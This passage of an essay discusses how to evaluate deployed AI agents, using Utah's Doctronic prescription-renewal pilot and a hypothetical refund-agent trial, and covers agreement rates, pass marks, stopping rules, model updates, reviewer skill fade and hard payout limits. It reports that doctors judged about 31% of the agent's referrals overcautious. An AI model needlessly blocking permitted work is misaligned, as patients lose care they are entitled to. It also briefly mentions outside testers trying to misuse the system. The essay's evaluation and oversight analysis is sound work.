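The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The original rule required only 250 patients across about 190 drugs, which could have left many of the drugs almost untested. Even under the new rule, 250 renewals without harm would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 1.2%, by the rule of three.

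In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the agent's referrals overcautious, or about 9% of all requests.

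Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second review could only raise the figure, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. If second doctors, like the first, would have approved 91% of all the recommended renewals, both doctors would have approved only 85%.

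The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might have missed it too. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

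### What the Utah pilot can't test

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Other pilots in the state have pass marks. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor the more generous figure of 97% would meet those thresholds.

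A pass mark on 250 cases would still misjudge some agents. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would have a 13% chance of scoring above 98%, and one with a true rate of 99% would have an 11% chance of falling short. The second stage of 1,000 requests would catch most agents that passed the first by luck.

Utah's pilots of AI systems that start new treatments also have a better rule for stopping than Doctronic's agreement does. Companies in those pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then loses its autonomy at once, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but doesn't specify what would trigger that. It requires the company to report harm it becomes aware of, so harm could go unreported if a patient goes to an emergency room and never mentions the renewal.

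About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its agent and the doctors disagreed, and the highest reported rating was "minor-to-moderate risk". The state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The time from request to pharmacy becomes a required measure only in the third phase, and there is no comparison group of ordinary renewals.

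The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state.

So far, the pilot has tested the agent only with a doctor approving every renewal, so it can't show what happens when doctors no longer do this. Once a group of medicines reaches the second phase, the state could randomly assign half of the patients taking them to continued advance review. If doctors would judge 3% of renewals inappropriate, about 6,100 patients in each arm would be enough to rule out an increase of one percentage point. A state programme could realistically enrol that many, but a trial measuring hospital admissions would have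 to be much larger.

### Model updates during the study

Vendors update their agents every few months, so a long trial may produce evidence about a product that nobody uses any more. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever an update affects, but a large trial takes too long to repeat each time. MASAI, for example, published its main safety result more than three years after the last woman enrolled.

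Freezing the agent for the whole trial avoids the problem but may be impractical if an update fixes a security flaw. The next best option is to update both groups on the same day, which keeps the comparison between policies fair. The result is then an average over versions, so it can't be used to certify each one. If four versions each handled a quarter of the requests in the refund trial, the confidence interval for a single version would extend about 0.30 points either way, which is wider than the margin.

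After the trial, the retailer can permanently keep a small random share of its reviewers, perhaps 5%, on the old policy, so that it can compare every later version with that policy. This also helps with what Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, calls "scope creep". According to TechTarget's summary, she is concerned that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without the same scrutiny. One such change is under discussion in Utah, where Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now refers to doctors. The 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those requests, because the agent didn't recommend renewing them.

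### Reviewers who know they are being watched

People often work more carefully during a study. In the refund trial, this would probably favour the old policy, since it relies more on reviewers' attention. The new policy could then be rejected even if it would have been safer in ordinary use.

A long trial that uses records the company already keeps will feel less like a test to reviewers than an hour in a laboratory. The retailer can also compare catch rates on seeded errors in the first and last months. If the rates fall steadily under the old policy, the later months are the better guide to how reviewers normally work. The retailer should not hide the study from staff to keep their behavior normal, because reviewers who discover secret tests may stop trusting the results.

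### Skills that fade

Reviewers who no longer handle simple refunds may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge hard ones, and new staff may never acquire it. A three-month trial would end before this happened, so a policy that becomes unsafe after two years could pass.

The retailer can test whether reviewers' skills fade by having every reviewer judge a few requests without seeing the agent's proposal at the start, after six months and after a year. Because the retailer assigned the policies at random, any gap that develops between the groups is probably an effect of the policy. With 100 reviewers in each group and five errors per person, the test could detect a ten-point drop in the catch rate, provided the errors are close to independent. If skills fade, reviewers could spend one day a month deciding simple refunds themselves, though this would use up some of the time saved.

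### Catastrophes that no trial can see

If a disaster happens once in a million requests, the sample-size formula gives about 336 million requests per group, which is more than any refund trial will reach. A trial that finds less everyday harm might even be misleading, because the new policy could prevent many small errors while making a rare disaster more likely.

For such events the retailer has to limit the damage instead of measuring how often they happen. If the payment system refuses any automatic refund over $100 and stops all automatic refunds once they total $20,000 in a day, the agent can't pay out more than that before someone checks, however badly it fails. Such a limit is easy to test, unlike the agent's error rate. Engineers can try to exceed it, and outsiders can try to trick the agent into helping them exceed it.

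Utah combined both approaches. Outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and the system has hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. This is a sensible way to handle the worst outcomes, but it protects only against the ones people have anticipated.
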